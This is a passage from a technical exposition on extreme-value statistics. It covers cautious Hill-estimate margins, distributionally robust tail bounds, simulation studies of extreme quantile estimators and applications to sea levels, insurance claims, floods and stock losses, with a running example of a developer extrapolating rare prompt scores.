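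Carpentier and Kim (2013), in *Adaptive confidence intervals for the tail coefficient in a wide second order class*, construct intervals that hold uniformly even when the second-order parameter is unknown. They too have to restrict the tails, to a second-order Pareto model.

### A margin on the safe side

A developer who cannot rule out a heavier tail can still choose which way to err. Underestimating the tail index makes a dangerous event look rarer than it is. A dike built on such an estimate floods more often than its designers intended, whereas an overestimate only makes the dike more expensive than necessary.

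Gösgens and colleagues therefore shrink the estimated tail exponent by a factor $1-\theta$:

$$\hat\alpha_\theta = \frac{1-\theta}{\hat\gamma}, \qquad 0 \le \theta < 1.$$

This is the same as dividing the Hill estimate by $1-\theta$. With $\theta = 0.2$, an estimated exponent of 2 becomes 1.6, and the tail index rises from 0.5 to 0.625.

The tail now looks too light only if $\hat\gamma$ falls below $(1-\theta)\gamma$. For an exact Pareto tail, $S = k\hat\gamma/\gamma$ is a sum of $k$ independent exponential variables with mean 1. For any $s > 0$,

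$$P\big(S \le k(1-\theta)\big) \le e^{sk(1-\theta)}\,E\left[e^{-sS}\right] = e^{sk(1-\theta)}(1+s)^{-k}.$$

The right-hand side is smallest at $s = \theta/(1-\theta)$, where it equals $e^{-kf(\theta)}$ with

$$f(\theta) = -\theta - \log(1-\theta).$$

So the chance of the harmful error falls exponentially in $k$. Gösgens and colleagues prove that the rate is the same for every power-law tail, exact or approximate. As $k$ grows and $k/n$ shrinks, the negative logarithm of the probability, divided by $kf(\theta)$, tends to 1.

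That statement concerns the logarithm of the probability, and at $k = 100$ the probability itself can be some way off. For $\theta = 0.2$, $f(\theta)$ is 0.0231 and $e^{-kf(\theta)}$ is 9.9 percent. The exact probability for a Pareto tail, from the gamma distribution, is 1.7 percent, so the exponential formula overstates it by a factor of almost six. (The exact probability is 2.2 percent if the threshold is the $k$-th largest observation, as Gösgens and colleagues define it.) For a Pareto tail the formula can only overstate the probability, but for other tails no such bound holds at a fixed $k$.

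### The price of caution

At the level where the fitted line gives an estimated probability of one in a billion, shrinking the exponent multiplies that estimate by $d^{\theta}$. The table uses $k = 100$, a threshold of 10, a Hill estimate of 0.5 and $d = 20$ million.

| θ | Exponential formula | Exact chance of too light a tail (Pareto) | Factor on the one-in-a-billion probability | One-in-a-billion score |
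|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 51% | 1 | 44,700 |
| 0.1 | 59% | 16% | 5.4 | 114,000 |
| 0.2 | 9.9% | 1.7% | 29 | 366,000 |
| 0.3 | 0.35% | 0.04% | 155 | 1.6 million |

With $\theta = 0.2$, the developer reports that scores above 44,700 occur once in 35 million prompts instead of once in a billion. With more data, a smaller margin would give the same protection. With 20,000 prompts and $k = 400$, a margin of $\theta = 0.1$ leaves a 2 percent chance that the estimated tail is too light, and it raises the reported probability by a factor of only 5.4.

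For an exact Pareto tail, the estimate with $\theta = 0.2$ is a one-sided 98.3 percent confidence limit for the tail index. Gösgens and colleagues extend the rate to other power-law tails and prove that, within a certain class, no estimator gives the same protection with less bias.

Estimators in this class use only the $k$ largest observations and are scale-invariant, meaning they don't change when every score is multiplied by a constant. Suppose that, for at least one tail whose log-log slope converges smoothly, the probability that such an estimator exceeds $(1-\theta)\alpha$ does not vanish. Then the probability that it makes some power-law tail look too light cannot fall faster than $e^{-kf(\theta)}$, up to lower-order terms in the exponent.

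The proof compares two tails, for example with exponents 2 and 1.6. A sample from the heavier tail resembles a typical sample from the lighter one with probability roughly $e^{-kf(0.2)}$. An estimator that returns more than 1.6 for typical samples from the lighter tail also does so for these samples from the heavier tail, and so overestimates their true exponent of 1.6. A rescaled version of Pickands's estimator, another scale-invariant method, has a strictly lower rate at the same bias.

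Without scale invariance, the result fails. Gösgens and colleagues give the counterexample

$$(1-\varepsilon)\,\frac{\log(n/k)}{\log X_{(k)}}, \qquad 0 < \varepsilon < \theta,$$

which eventually has less bias and a faster rate. In practice it is useless for the developer. With $\varepsilon = 0.1$ and a threshold of 10, it estimates the exponent at 1.53. Multiplying every score by ten changes the estimate to 0.76.

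A fixed margin $\theta$ also makes the estimate converge to $(1-\theta)\alpha$ instead of $\alpha$, however many prompts the developer collects. A scale-invariant estimator that converges to the true exponent must let the margin shrink as $k$ grows, and the probability of the harmful error then falls more slowly, at about $e^{-k\theta^2/2}$.

### What the guarantee leaves out

The guarantee holds for each power-law distribution separately as the sample grows, but it cannot hold uniformly, meaning from the same sample size onward for all of them. A tail can bend at $t_0$ and have a very small exponent beyond that point. As $t_0$ increases, the sample becomes indistinguishable from one without the bend, yet a uniformly safe estimator must still stay below the small exponent. Since that exponent can be arbitrarily close to zero, such an estimator would have to converge to zero, the exponent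 of an infinitely heavy tail, for every distribution.

The margin of $\theta = 0.2$ protects the developer against noise in 100 log ratios, but not against a bend in the tail at one in 500,000. With that bend, the true one-in-a-billion score is 2 million, while the cautious estimate is 366,000.

Even a smooth departure from a power law can reduce the protection the margin gives, if it biases the Hill estimate downward. Gösgens and colleagues show that when the estimate has a relative bias $b$ that is large compared with its noise, the rate for small margins becomes $k(\theta+b)^2/2$, provided $\theta + b$ stays positive. If the developer's scores were exact Pareto values plus 1, the Hill estimate at $k = 100$ would average about 8.5 percent too low. The chance of estimating too light a tail at $\theta = 0.2$ would then rise from 1.7 percent to roughly 10 percent.

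### The worst tail within a set distance

Blanchet, He and Murthy (2020), in *On distributionally robust extreme value analysis*, address model error directly. They treat the fitted distribution $Q$ as a reference and compute the largest tail probability among all distributions $P$ within a distance $\delta$ of it:

$$\sup\{P(X > x) : D(P, Q) \le \delta\}.$$

The result depends heavily on how one measures distance. The usual choice is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, the average under $P$ of the log ratio of the two densities. Blanchet and colleagues show that every Kullback-Leibler neighbourhood of a power law, however small, contains distributions whose tails fall only logarithmically. They call the resulting worst cases "neither useful nor interesting".

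They use the Rényi divergence instead, which penalizes large density ratios more severely:

$$D_\eta(P,Q) = \frac{1}{\eta-1}\log E_Q\left[\left(\frac{dP}{dQ}\right)^{\eta}\right], \qquad \eta > 1.$$

Suppose $P$ raises the probability of a rare event from $p$ to $p'$. The density ratio there is about $p'/p$, which contributes $p\,(p'/p)^\eta$ to the expectation. Keeping this below a constant $C$ means that

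$$p' \le C^{1/\eta}\,p^{\,1-1/\eta}.$$

The worst-case tail is again a power law, with its exponent multiplied by $1 - 1/\eta$. This is the same change of slope as in the rescaled Hill estimate with $\theta = 1/\eta$. The distance $\delta$ affects only the constant.

Blanchet and colleagues apply the method to a fitted distribution of block maxima, the largest values in successive batches of data. The same calculation works for the developer's fitted Pareto tail above the threshold. With $\delta = 0.1$:

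| Distance | Worst-case tail index | Factor on the one-in-a-billion probability | Worst-case frequency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rényi, η = 5 | 0.625 | 25 | 1 in 40 million |
| Rényi, η = 2 | 1 | 1,450 | 1 in 690,000 |
| Kullback-Leibler | none (slower than any power law) | 180,000 | 1 in 5,600 |

The Kullback-Leibler bound is hardly better than what the developer could infer by noting that none of the 5,000 prompts scored above 44,700.

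Whether the neighbourhood includes the tail that bends at 500,000 depends on $\eta$ and $\delta$. When the tail index rises from 0.5 to 1, the Rényi divergence from the fitted line is infinite for every $\eta$ of 2 or more. A neighbourhood with $\eta = 5$ therefore excludes this tail however large $\delta$ is. With $\eta = 1.5$, the divergence is only 0.00008, so a neighbourhood with $\delta = 0.0001$ contains the bent tail. That neighbourhood raises the probability about 110 times, while one with $\delta = 0.1$ raises it about 10,000 times. We cannot tell from a hundred exceedances which $\delta$ is right.

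Blanchet and Murthy (2016), in the preprint of the same title, propose a way to choose both $\eta$ and $\delta$. They either use expert knowledge to set $\eta$ or choose it so that the worst-case tail index equals the upper confidence limit of the fitted one. For the developer, an upper limit of 0.6 gives $\eta = 6$. They then estimate $\delta$ from the distance between the data and the fitted model. Without expert knowledge, both settings come from the observed range, so the procedure measures misfit there and cannot detect a bend beyond it.

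The method works well in one of Blanchet and Murthy's examples, where they draw 2,000 values from a Pareto distribution with exponent 1.1 and add 50 to every value above 5. Most of the standard 95 percent intervals for the level exceeded once in 1,000 draws lie far below the true level, while the robust bound stays above it for every block size they try. But about 17 percent of the draws lie beyond the jump, so the sample contains plenty of evidence of the misfit. They also use their knowledge that the mean is finite to set the worst-case tail index to 1.

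### When the margin is too large to act on

Suppose the developer would add an expensive safeguard if more than 100 in a billion prompts scored above 44,700. The fitted line predicts one such prompt in a billion. The estimate rises to 29 with $\theta = 0.2$, and to 1,450 with a Rényi neighbourhood of $\eta = 2$ and $\delta = 0.1$. The data are the same in all three cases, so the decision depends entirely on the margin the developer chose.

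Some distances make this problem worse, including the Wasserstein distance, which Birghila and colleagues study. It is the smallest average shift that turns one distribution into another. In its simplest form, allowing an average shift of $\delta$ gives a worst-case tail probability of about $\delta/x$ at high levels $x$, whatever the fitted tail index. If $\delta$ is a tenth of a point, as many as one prompt in 450,000 could score above 44,700, about 2,200 times the fitted frequency.

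Defenders reply that the alternative is false precision. Blanchet and colleagues cite Stuart Coles's warning that extrapolation relies on unverifiable assumptions, so that stated uncertainties are only lower bounds. Defenders also argue that a well-chosen measure of distance between distributions keeps the margin moderate. Blanchet and Murthy's rainfall example uses 48 years of annual maxima from south-west England. The fitted 100-year level is 98.6 millimetres and the worst case is about 132, or 34 percent higher, which engineers could build to. But 100 years is only about twice the length of the record, and the margin grows as the extrapolation goes further. Blanchet and Murthy name a less conservative bound as a goal for future research.

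Another approach restricts the shape of the tail instead of its distance from a fitted model. Bai, Lam and Zhang (2023), in *A Distributionally Robust Optimization Framework for Extreme Event Estimation*, argue that this avoids the bias-variance trade-off of parametric methods, though they acknowledge a "conservativeness-variance tradeoff" in its place. Birghila and colleagues describe a version by Lam and Mottet that requires only a convex density beyond the centre of the distribution. In this version, the worst case can put probability at infinity.

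Convexity does little to restrict remote events in the running example. Suppose the developer takes the probability of exceeding the threshold, and the density and its slope there, from the fitted Pareto tail. A convex density must stay above its tangent, but the area under the tangent is only a third of the probability beyond the threshold. The other two thirds could lie at any distance, so up to 1.3 percent of prompts could score above 44,700.

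Knowledge from outside the sample can limit how large the extreme scores are. If the mean score is finite and the tail is a power law beyond 500,000, its index there cannot exceed 1, and the one-in-a-billion score is at most 2 million. But the 5,000 prompts cannot establish whether the mean is finite, because that depends on the unobserved tail. The developer would have to establish it from how the scores arise.

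## Simulation studies of extreme quantile estimates

In a simulation, the researcher chooses the distribution and so knows its true one-in-a-billion level. Danielsson and de Vries (1997), in *Beyond the Sample*, draw samples from heavy-tailed distributions and "estimate back known theoretical quantities". Such experiments show how large the errors are at sample sizes common in practice, including the errors from choosing $k$ and estimating $\rho$. They can also show how often a 95 percent interval contains the true level.

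Simulation results apply only to the distributions and extrapolation distances that the researcher tests. Most published studies estimate quantiles near the edge of the sample, which is much less extrapolation than the developer needs.

### The 96 configurations

The largest of these comparisons is by Allouche and colleagues, who used 48 models from seven heavy-tailed families. They drew 1,000 samples of $n = 500$ observations from each model and estimated the levels exceeded with probability $1/n$ (1 in 500) and $1/(2n)$ (1 in 1,000). They compared the plain Weissman estimator with their refined version, which takes the slope from fewer observations, and with six other bias-reducing estimators. One of the six is Gomes and Pestana's corrected Weissman estimator, and the other five use the ordinary Weissman formula with a bias-reduced slope.

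Their error measure, which they abbreviate as RMSE, is the average of $(\hat q/q - 1)^2$. The R stands for "relative", and they take no square root. The table covers the Burr distribution with $\gamma = 0.25$ and a target of 1 in 500. It reports the square root of their measure, so 14 percent means a typical error of 14 percent of the true level.

| ρ | Plain Weissman | Refined | Corrected Weissman | Best of the other five |
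|---|---|---|---|---|
| −2 | 14% | 13% | 14% | 18% |
| −1 | 39% | 16% | 14% | 21% |
| −0.5 | over 100% | 20% | 26% | 12% |
| −0.25 | over 100% | 30% | over 100% | 18% |
| −0.125 | over 100% | 52% | over 100% | 56% |

When the tail approaches a power law quickly ($\rho = -2$), the plain estimator does about as well as the best alternatives. At $\rho = -0.125$, only the refined estimator and one of its competitors have errors well below 100 percent. For the 1-in-1,000 target, which is only twice as rare, the refined estimator's error rises from 52 to 66 percent, and the errors of all seven others exceed 100 percent.

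Across all configurations, the refined estimator had the smallest error 30 times, the corrected Weissman estimator 24 times, the plain estimator 8 times, and the other five methods 32 times between them. In the remaining two configurations, a Burr distribution with $\gamma = 0.5$ and $\rho = -0.125$ at both targets, every method had an error above 100 percent. Allouche and colleagues report that every method also exceeded 100 percent in preliminary experiments with $\gamma = 1$ for the Burr family and for a family they call NHW, so they left those models out of the study. For the three families they tested at $\gamma = 1$ (Fisher, inverse gamma and Student), the refined estimator's error at 1 in 500 was between 60 and 71 percent.

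The plain estimator performed poorly partly because of how $k$ was chosen. Allouche and colleagues used the same automatic rule for every method, which looks for a stretch of $k$ between 15 and 375 where the estimates vary little. For the Burr distribution with $\rho = -0.5$, direct calculation gives the plain estimator an error of about 22 percent when $k$ is fixed at 34, close to the refined estimator's 20 percent. Its error reaches 100 percent only when $k$ is around 200 or more, which puts two fifths of the sample above the threshold. So in this case the refined estimator's main advantage is that it is less sensitive to a bad choice of $k$, which is useful because a good value isn't known in advance for real data.

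The bias corrections can also increase the error. In the NHW family, the departure from a power law contains a logarithm, so it does not have the form that the corrections are designed for. With $\gamma = 0.125$ and $\rho = -1$, the plain estimator's error was 4.5 percent and the refined estimator's was 12 percent. The plain estimator came first in eight configurations, all from this family with $\rho$ at $-1$ or $-2$. But the refined estimator came first in 16 of the 30 NHW configurations.

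The error measure penalises overestimates more than underestimates. An estimate far below the true level adds at most 1 to the average, while one ten times too high adds 81. A method that always estimated zero would score 1 and do better than the plain estimator in many of the high-bias cases. A developer worried about underestimating a dangerous score would want a different measure, such as the squared error of the logarithm.

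### Comparison with the sample quantile

The study doesn't include a benchmark that avoids extrapolation. The obvious choice for a tail probability of 1 in 500 with 500 observations is the largest observation. For the Burr distributions in the table, its error works out at 57 percent when $\rho = -2$ and 129 percent when $\rho = -0.125$. The refined estimator is much more accurate than this benchmark in both cases, while the plain estimator with automatic $k$ is more accurate only when the bias is small or moderate.

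For an exact Pareto tail, theory gives the comparison at any target that the sample can still measure. The log of the sample quantile has variance of about $\gamma^2/(np)$, and the log of the Weissman estimate has variance $\gamma^2(1+(\log d)^2)/k$. Their ratio is

$$\frac{d}{1+(\log d)^2},$$

which is above 1 for every $d$ above 1. It is only 1.4 at $d = 5$ but reaches 2 at $d = 20$. For the developer's one-in-1,000 score, which about five of the 5,000 prompts should exceed, the Weissman estimate has a standard error of 0.16 on the log scale and the sample quantile 0.22. Extrapolation therefore pays even inside the sample, provided that the bias is small.

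### Nominal and actual coverage

Peng and Qi (2006), in *Confidence regions for high quantiles of a heavy tailed distribution*, measured the coverage of nominal 90 percent intervals. They drew 10,000 samples of 1,000 observations from each of four Burr and two Fréchet distributions and estimated the levels exceeded with probability 0.01 and 0.001, for $k$ from 20 to 300.

A simulation study compared three ways of building a confidence interval around the Weissman estimate: the usual normal approximation on the log scale, inverting a likelihood ratio test, and data tilting. For each candidate value of the quantile, data tilting finds the smallest reweighting of the observations that would make the estimate equal that value, and it rejects values that need too much reweighting. Data tilting generally had the most accurate coverage, especially at large $k$, and its intervals were usually the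 shortest.

They also give the coverage of an empirical likelihood interval for the quantile, which does not extrapolate, although they say the comparison does not make much sense. It covered the true quantile in 76 percent of samples at 0.01 and in 60 percent at 0.001, which was less accurate than the other three methods at most values of $k$. The coverage at 0.001 could hardly have been higher, because about 37 percent of samples of 1,000 contain no observation above that level and the interval cannot extend past the largest observation.

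Peng and Qi also derive how far the normal interval falls short when the bias is negligible. Their version leaves out the threshold's noise, and its coverage is approximately

$$0.90 - \frac{0.17}{(\log d)^2}.$$

With $k = 100$ this gives 87 percent for the 0.01 level and 89 percent for the 0.001 level. For the one-in-a-billion score the shortfall is less than a tenth of a percentage point. This particular error shrinks as the extrapolation goes further, because the noise in the slope becomes much larger than the noise in the threshold.

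Bias does far more damage. One of the distributions in the study is a Burr with $\gamma = 1$ and $\rho = -0.5$, which is the square of the Burr variable in the earlier bias example. Squaring doubles every logarithm, so the coverage is the same for both. For 1,000 observations and the 0.001 level, a calculation that treats the Hill estimate as gamma-distributed gives the normal interval these approximate coverages:

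| k | Nominal coverage | Calculated coverage |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 90% | 90% |
| 100 | 90% | 80% |
| 200 | 90% | 20% |
| 300 | 90% | under 1% |

As $k$ grows, the confidence interval narrows and the bias increases, so the narrowest intervals are the most likely to miss the true quantile.

For the developer's 5,000 prompts, with $k = 100$ and scores from the Burr example, the same calculation gives an actual coverage of about 92 percent for a nominal 95 percent interval for the one-in-a-billion score. Coverage stays close to 95 percent because the noise is still larger than the bias.

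An interval can also have close to its nominal coverage but miss much more often on one side than the other. For an exact Pareto tail with $k = 100$, a nominal 90 percent interval for the one-in-a-billion score covers the true score in 89.7 percent of samples. The true score lies above the upper limit in 7.3 percent of samples and below the lower limit in 3.0 percent. A developer who treats the upper limit as a 95 percent safety bound would therefore have an error rate of 7.3 percent instead of the intended 5 percent.

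Daouia and colleagues found that confidence intervals for extreme expectiles had poor coverage even when the distribution was very close to Pareto, because the usual variance formula was far from the actual variance. Part of that problem is specific to expectiles, but a tail that looks like a power law is still not enough reason to trust a variance formula.

To improve coverage, Buitendag, Beirlant and de Wet (2020), in *Confidence intervals for extreme Pareto‐type quantiles*, build intervals from a new pivotal quantity, a function of the data and the unknown quantile whose limiting distribution does not depend on unknown parameters. They report more accurate coverage and derive a second set of intervals from a saddlepoint approximation, which is usually more accurate than a normal approximation in small samples. Buitendag's thesis, *Extreme quantile inference* (2020), combines these intervals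 with a bias-reduced slope from ridge regression, and he describes the result as accurate and narrow.

### Contaminated samples

All the simulations so far draw each sample from a single smooth distribution. In *Robust Extreme Quantile Estimation for Pareto-Type tails through an Exponential Regression Model*, Minkah, de Wet and Ghosh replaced a few percent of the observations with draws from a distribution with a larger scale and a heavier tail. With 500 observations and a target tail probability of 1 in 1,000, the Weissman estimator with the Hill slope did badly, and for Fréchet data most of its errors were too large to fit on the graphs. Two robust estimators, which give less weight to observations that fit the model poorly, stayed much closer to the true quantile.

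However, the "true quantile" here is that of the uncontaminated distribution, which is the right target if the extra observations are recording errors. If they are real, they determine the extreme quantiles of the whole population. Suppose 98 percent of the developer's prompts follow the fitted line and 2 percent come from a Pareto distribution with tail index 1 and smallest value 1. The one-in-a-billion score is then 20 million instead of 44,700. An estimator that discounts the 2 percent as outliers would miss the prompts that determine this quantile. Before using a robust method, the developer would have to read the highest-scoring prompts to decide whether their scores are errors.

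### How far the simulations extrapolate

The extrapolation ratio equals $k$ at a target of $1/n$, so it ranged from 15 to 375 in the study by Allouche and colleagues, and from 30 to 750 at a target of $1/(2n)$. In Peng and Qi's simulations it ranged from 2 to 300. The developer's ratio for the one-in-a-billion score is 20 million.

The short extrapolation distances in these studies reflect their intended applications, such as insurance claims and financial losses. Longer distances would not require more computation. Whether the target is one in a thousand or one in a billion, each estimate needs only the 500 or 1,000 observations, and the true quantile comes from a formula.

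Such short tests can miss large errors further into the tail, as a lognormal distribution shows. Its tail is lighter than any power law but can closely resemble one over a limited range. For 5,000 draws from a standard lognormal with $k = 100$, the Hill estimate averages 0.37. The typical Weissman estimate is 23 percent too high at $1/n$ and 32 percent too high at $1/(2n)$, so the method would look acceptable in a study of the usual design. At one in a billion, the estimate is 9.3 times the true value. The fitted line would also predict that one prompt in 2.3 million exceeds the true one-in-a-billion score, which overstates the probability by a factor of 430.

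De Valk (2013), in *Approximation of high quantiles from intermediate quantiles*, tested extrapolation over much longer distances. He used sample sizes from 32 to 65,536, with 1,000 samples at each size, and set the target probability at $1/n^2$. For $n = 32{,}768$, that is about one in a billion, and the extrapolation ratio, $kn$, is about 3.3 million if $k$ is 100.

This study compares two estimators other than Weissman's. One extrapolates with a generalized Pareto tail, using the moment estimator of Dekkers and colleagues. The other, which de Valk proposes, uses three order statistics and a broader model that also covers lognormal and Weibull tails. Both performed reasonably well on two distributions with power-law tails. On lognormal data, the generalized Pareto estimates stayed too high even as the sample grew, while the estimates from the broader model converged.

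Two features of the design make these results look better than a developer could expect. For each sample size, de Valk chose the $k$ that gave the smallest error, which requires knowing the true quantile. He also measured errors on a forgiving scale:

$$\nu = \frac{\log P(X > \hat q)}{\log p} - 1,$$

where $P(X > \hat q)$ is the true probability of exceeding the estimated level. If the estimated one-in-a-billion score is really a one-in-10-billion score, $\nu$ is only 0.11. For the developer's estimate with an exact Pareto tail, the 95 percent range of $\nu$ is about $\pm 0.16$, which corresponds to a factor of 27 in the probability. De Valk argues that a weaker standard is appropriate over such distances unless one makes stronger assumptions about the tail, and he also says that applications would benefit from a stricter one.

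Hall, Peng and Tajvidi (2002) seem more optimistic in *Effect of extrapolation on coverage accuracy of prediction intervals*. They studied forecasts from Pareto-type data over periods longer than the record and concluded, from theory and numerical work, that one can predict "exponentially far into the future without committing serious errors". This fits the earlier condition that $(\log d)/\sqrt k$ must tend to zero, which allows $d$ to grow almost as fast as $e^{\sqrt k}$. With $k = 100$, $e^{\sqrt k}$ is about 22,000, and the developer's ratio is 900 times larger. Their result also concerns the coverage of prediction intervals, which can be accurate even when the intervals are too wide to help with a decision.

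In some fields, researchers can test a long extrapolation by producing more data. Duffy's *Estimating extremely small Monte Carlo P-values cheaply* applies a tail estimator to genetic association studies, where very small p-values come from simulated test statistics. Anyone who doubts such a p-value can check it with more computation, by running more simulations. A developer who can generate prompts from the same distribution as real users' prompts could also test an extrapolation this way, up to the number of prompts the budget allows.

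### A calculation for one in a billion

None of these studies reports the error of a Weissman tail probability at a ratio of 20 million, so the figures below come from a short calculation that assumes an exact Pareto tail.

Let $x$ be the level exceeded with probability $p$, and let $V$ be the true probability of exceeding the threshold, which varies from sample to sample around $k/n$. Then $x/X_{(k+1)} = (V/p)^\gamma$. The Hill estimate is $\gamma S/k$, where $S$ has a gamma distribution with shape $k$ and is independent of $V$. Putting both into the probability formula gives

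$$\hat p = \frac{k}{n}\left(\frac{V}{p}\right)^{-k/S}.$$

The tail index has cancelled, so one table serves for every exact Pareto tail. Each repetition of a simulation needs only two random numbers, a gamma value for $S$ and a beta value with parameters $k+1$ and $n-k$ for $V$. For 5,000 prompts and $k = 100$, the ratio of the estimated probability to the true one has approximately this distribution:

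| True probability | 5th percentile | Median | 95th percentile | Within a factor of 2 | Within a factor of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 5,000 | 0.41 | 0.98 | 2.0 | 86% | over 99.9% |
| 1 in a million | 0.15 | 0.97 | 4.2 | 51% | 97% |
| 1 in a billion | 0.042 | 0.95 | 12 | 32% | 83% |

Most simulation studies extrapolate only as far as the first row, where the method works well. At one in a billion, only a third of estimates fall within a factor of two of the truth. About 11 percent are too low by more than a factor of ten, and 6 percent are too high by more than a factor of ten. In one sample in 20, the developer would report that a score occurs less than once in 24 billion prompts when it actually occurs once in a billion.

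The quantile estimates deteriorate in the same way. With $\gamma = 0.5$, the root mean squared relative error rises from 25 percent at 1 in 5,000 to about 174 percent at 1 in a billion. At 1 in a billion, the plain Weissman estimator fails the standard that Allouche and colleagues used to exclude the models with $\gamma = 1$, even when the tail is an exact power law.

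## Sea-level, insurance and market records

With real data, nobody knows the true extreme quantile. Researchers can compare an estimate with other estimates or with the largest observation, but they can test the extrapolation only by comparing the estimate with observations left out of the fit, which requires a long enough record.

### The Dutch dike standard

In 1953 a storm surge broke through the sea dikes in the south-west of the Netherlands and killed more than 1,800 people in the country. The Dutch government then set a standard that the sea should have a 1 in 10,000 chance of rising above the dikes in any given year. Mosselman, in *Rare and extreme events in the management of flooding risks*, reports that Dutch law later required this level of protection against storm surges and a lower one, 1 in 1,250, against floods from the Rhine. Working out how high a safe dike must be led to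 new statistical theory as well as applied work, and de Haan (1990) describes both in *Fighting the arch–enemy with mathematics*.

Dekkers and de Haan (1989), in *On the Estimation of the Extreme-Value Index and Large Quantile Estimation*, studied high tides at the island of Terschelling from 1932 to 1985. They could not use earlier data, because the closure of the Zuider Zee in 1932 had changed the tides around the island. To get roughly independent observations, they kept only winter tides that were above a threshold and far enough apart in time, which left 588 tides.

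The Weissman estimator is a poor fit for this problem, because the Hill estimate rules out an upper limit to the sea level and depends on where the tide gauge has its zero. Dekkers and de Haan used Pickands's estimator instead, which allows for light tails and upper limits. It compares two gaps between order statistics:

$$\hat\gamma = \frac{1}{\log 2}\,\log\frac{X_{(m)} - X_{(2m)}}{X_{(2m)} - X_{(4m)}}.$$

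Each gap is the rise in level when the return period doubles. If the gaps stay equal, the estimate is zero. If they shrink, it is negative and the levels approach an upper limit. Extrapolation then means adding up the gaps for all further doublings, each $2^{\hat\gamma}$ times the one before:

$$\hat q(p) = X_{(m)} + \left(X_{(m)} - X_{(2m)}\right)\frac{\left(m/(np)\right)^{\hat\gamma} - 1}{1 - 2^{-\hat\gamma}}.$$

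Dekkers and de Haan used the top 268 tides to estimate a tail index of about −0.17, which implies an upper limit on tide height. But their variance formula gives this estimate a standard error of about 0.22, so the tides are also compatible with a power-law tail.

This uncertainty matters a great deal at 1 in 10,000. Suppose the extrapolation starts from the 50th highest tide, which the sea exceeds about once a year. The target is then about 9,300 times rarer, or 13.2 doublings away. With a tail index of −0.17, the formula puts the target 6.3 gaps above the starting level, and no tide can rise more than 8 gaps above that level. With a tail index of zero the target is 13.2 gaps up, and with 0.05 it is 17. If the gap were 20 centimetres, the three estimates would be 1.3, 2.6 and 3.4 metres above the starting level. Dekkers and de Haan plotted a less extreme level, with a yearly probability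 of 1 in 1,000, and still found that a small change in the tail index changed the result greatly.

Dillingh, de Haan and colleagues (1993) re-estimated the official levels for the Dutch coast in *De basispeilen langs de Nederlandse kust*. Some of their records went back to 1881, but a century of data is only about a hundredth of the target return period. They applied several methods, including the generalized Pareto distribution, and warned that the data could not fully meet the statistical assumptions and that the extrapolation was very large. They recommended also using other methods, such as models of the Wadden Sea, to find out how high a surge could get.

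### Insurance claims

Allouche and colleagues illustrated their refined Weissman estimator with 371 automobile claims from the Belgian reinsurer Secura. The claims date from 1998 to 2001, and each was at least 1.2 million euros after correction for inflation. They estimated the level that one claim in 371 exceeds, so the extrapolation ratio equals $k$. They chose $k$ separately for each estimator, using the automatic rule from their simulations.

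| Estimator | k | Tail index | Estimated level (million euros) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain Weissman | 177 | 0.34 | 11.8 |
| Refined Weissman | 210 (69 for the slope) | 0.28 | 8.3 |
| Corrected Weissman | 203 | 0.25 | 8.2 |
| Five others with a bias-reduced slope | 190–202 | 0.25 | 7.1 |

The first two rows differ almost entirely because of the slope. With the plain estimator's threshold of about 2 million euros, a tail index of 0.28 would give 8.4 million instead of 11.8 million. The plain estimator uses nearly half of the claims to estimate the slope, so many that bias is likely. Allouche and colleagues also report that the refined and corrected estimates stay stable over a wide range of $k$ around the chosen values.

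They judged only the refined and corrected estimates plausible, because both are close to the largest claim, 7.9 million, and both fit an earlier analysis of the same data. That analysis put the 1-in-200 level at 7.2 million and the 1-in-1,000 level at 10.9 million. A 1-in-371 level should lie between them, but the plain estimate is too high and the five others are slightly too low.

Neither reason is strong. The earlier figures are extrapolations from the same 371 claims, and the largest claim varies too much from sample to sample to stand in for the true level. It is still some evidence against the plain estimate. If that estimate's fitted line were right, about three claims in a sample of this size should exceed 7.9 million, and the chance of seeing none would be about 4 percent. But the largest claim cannot show which of the other estimates is best. With a true level of 7.1 million and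 a tail index of 0.25, the largest of 371 claims would reach 7.9 million in almost half of all samples. The refined estimator's 95 percent interval, from 5.4 to 11.2 million, includes all the estimates except the plain one.

The 371 claims arrived over four years, so the target is a claim the reinsurer should expect about once every four years. A once-in-a-century claim is 25 times rarer. If the slopes in the table stay the same, the plain estimate for that claim is 36 million and the refined estimate is 20 million. Neither figure can be checked against the data.

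### Floods with two causes

*Dealing with seasonal variability and inter-site dependence in regional flood frequency analysis* (Kinsvater, Deiters and Fried, 2017) estimates flood levels at eight stations in the Mulde basin in eastern Germany, using records of 83 to 102 years. It assumes that all stations share a tail index and pools their Hill estimates. At Lichtenwalde, which has 102 years of data, the Weissman formula gives a 100-year flow of 823 cubic metres per second, with a 95 percent interval from 521 to 1,125. The paper's rule for $k$ selects 21 exceedances there, so the extrapolation ratio is about 21.

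Melting snow feeds the basin's high flows in winter and spring, while short, heavy rain causes most of its summer floods. Kinsvater and colleagues therefore also fitted separate distributions to the winter and summer maxima and combined them. The combined model gives a 100-year flow of 963, well inside the first interval.

The estimates differ more for the summer 2002 flood, the largest in the record. Simple counting gives a return period of about 100 years, the seasonal model about 200 years, and the methods that use only annual maxima, including Weissman's, about 400 years.

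The fitted tail indices help explain the difference. They are 0.29 for winter and 0.41 for summer, but only 0.25 for a single distribution fitted to the annual maxima. Far enough into the tail, nearly all floods are summer floods, and a flood ten times rarer is about 2.6 times larger. A tail index of 0.25 implies a factor of only 1.8. This is a physical example of a tail that becomes heavier beyond most of the data. Hydrologists can suspect such a change because they know what causes the floods. A developer might look for a similar change by checking whether the highest-scoring prompts differ in kind from those just above the threshold.

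Kinsvater and colleagues caution that a curve closer to the largest observation is not always better, because it may overfit the sample. If an extreme flood occurs only once in a century, we can't tell from that one event whether its return period is 100, 200 or 400 years.

### Losses on the S&P 500

*Tail Risk Analysis for Financial Time Series* applies the Weissman estimator to 15,605 daily losses on the S&P 500 stock index from 1961 to 2022. With $k = 250$, the Hill estimate of the tail index is 0.34. The paper estimates the loss exceeded on 1 percent of days, which is 2.85 percent in the sample. With the slope held fixed, the Weissman estimates agree well with that figure for $k$ between 150 and 300.

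This agreement is weak evidence that extrapolation works, because the target lies well inside the sample. About 156 of the 15,605 losses exceed it, so the extrapolation ratio ranges only from 0.96 to 1.9. At $k = 156$ the estimate is the sample quantile. Even at $k = 300$, a tail index 20 percent too high would raise the estimate by less than 5 percent.

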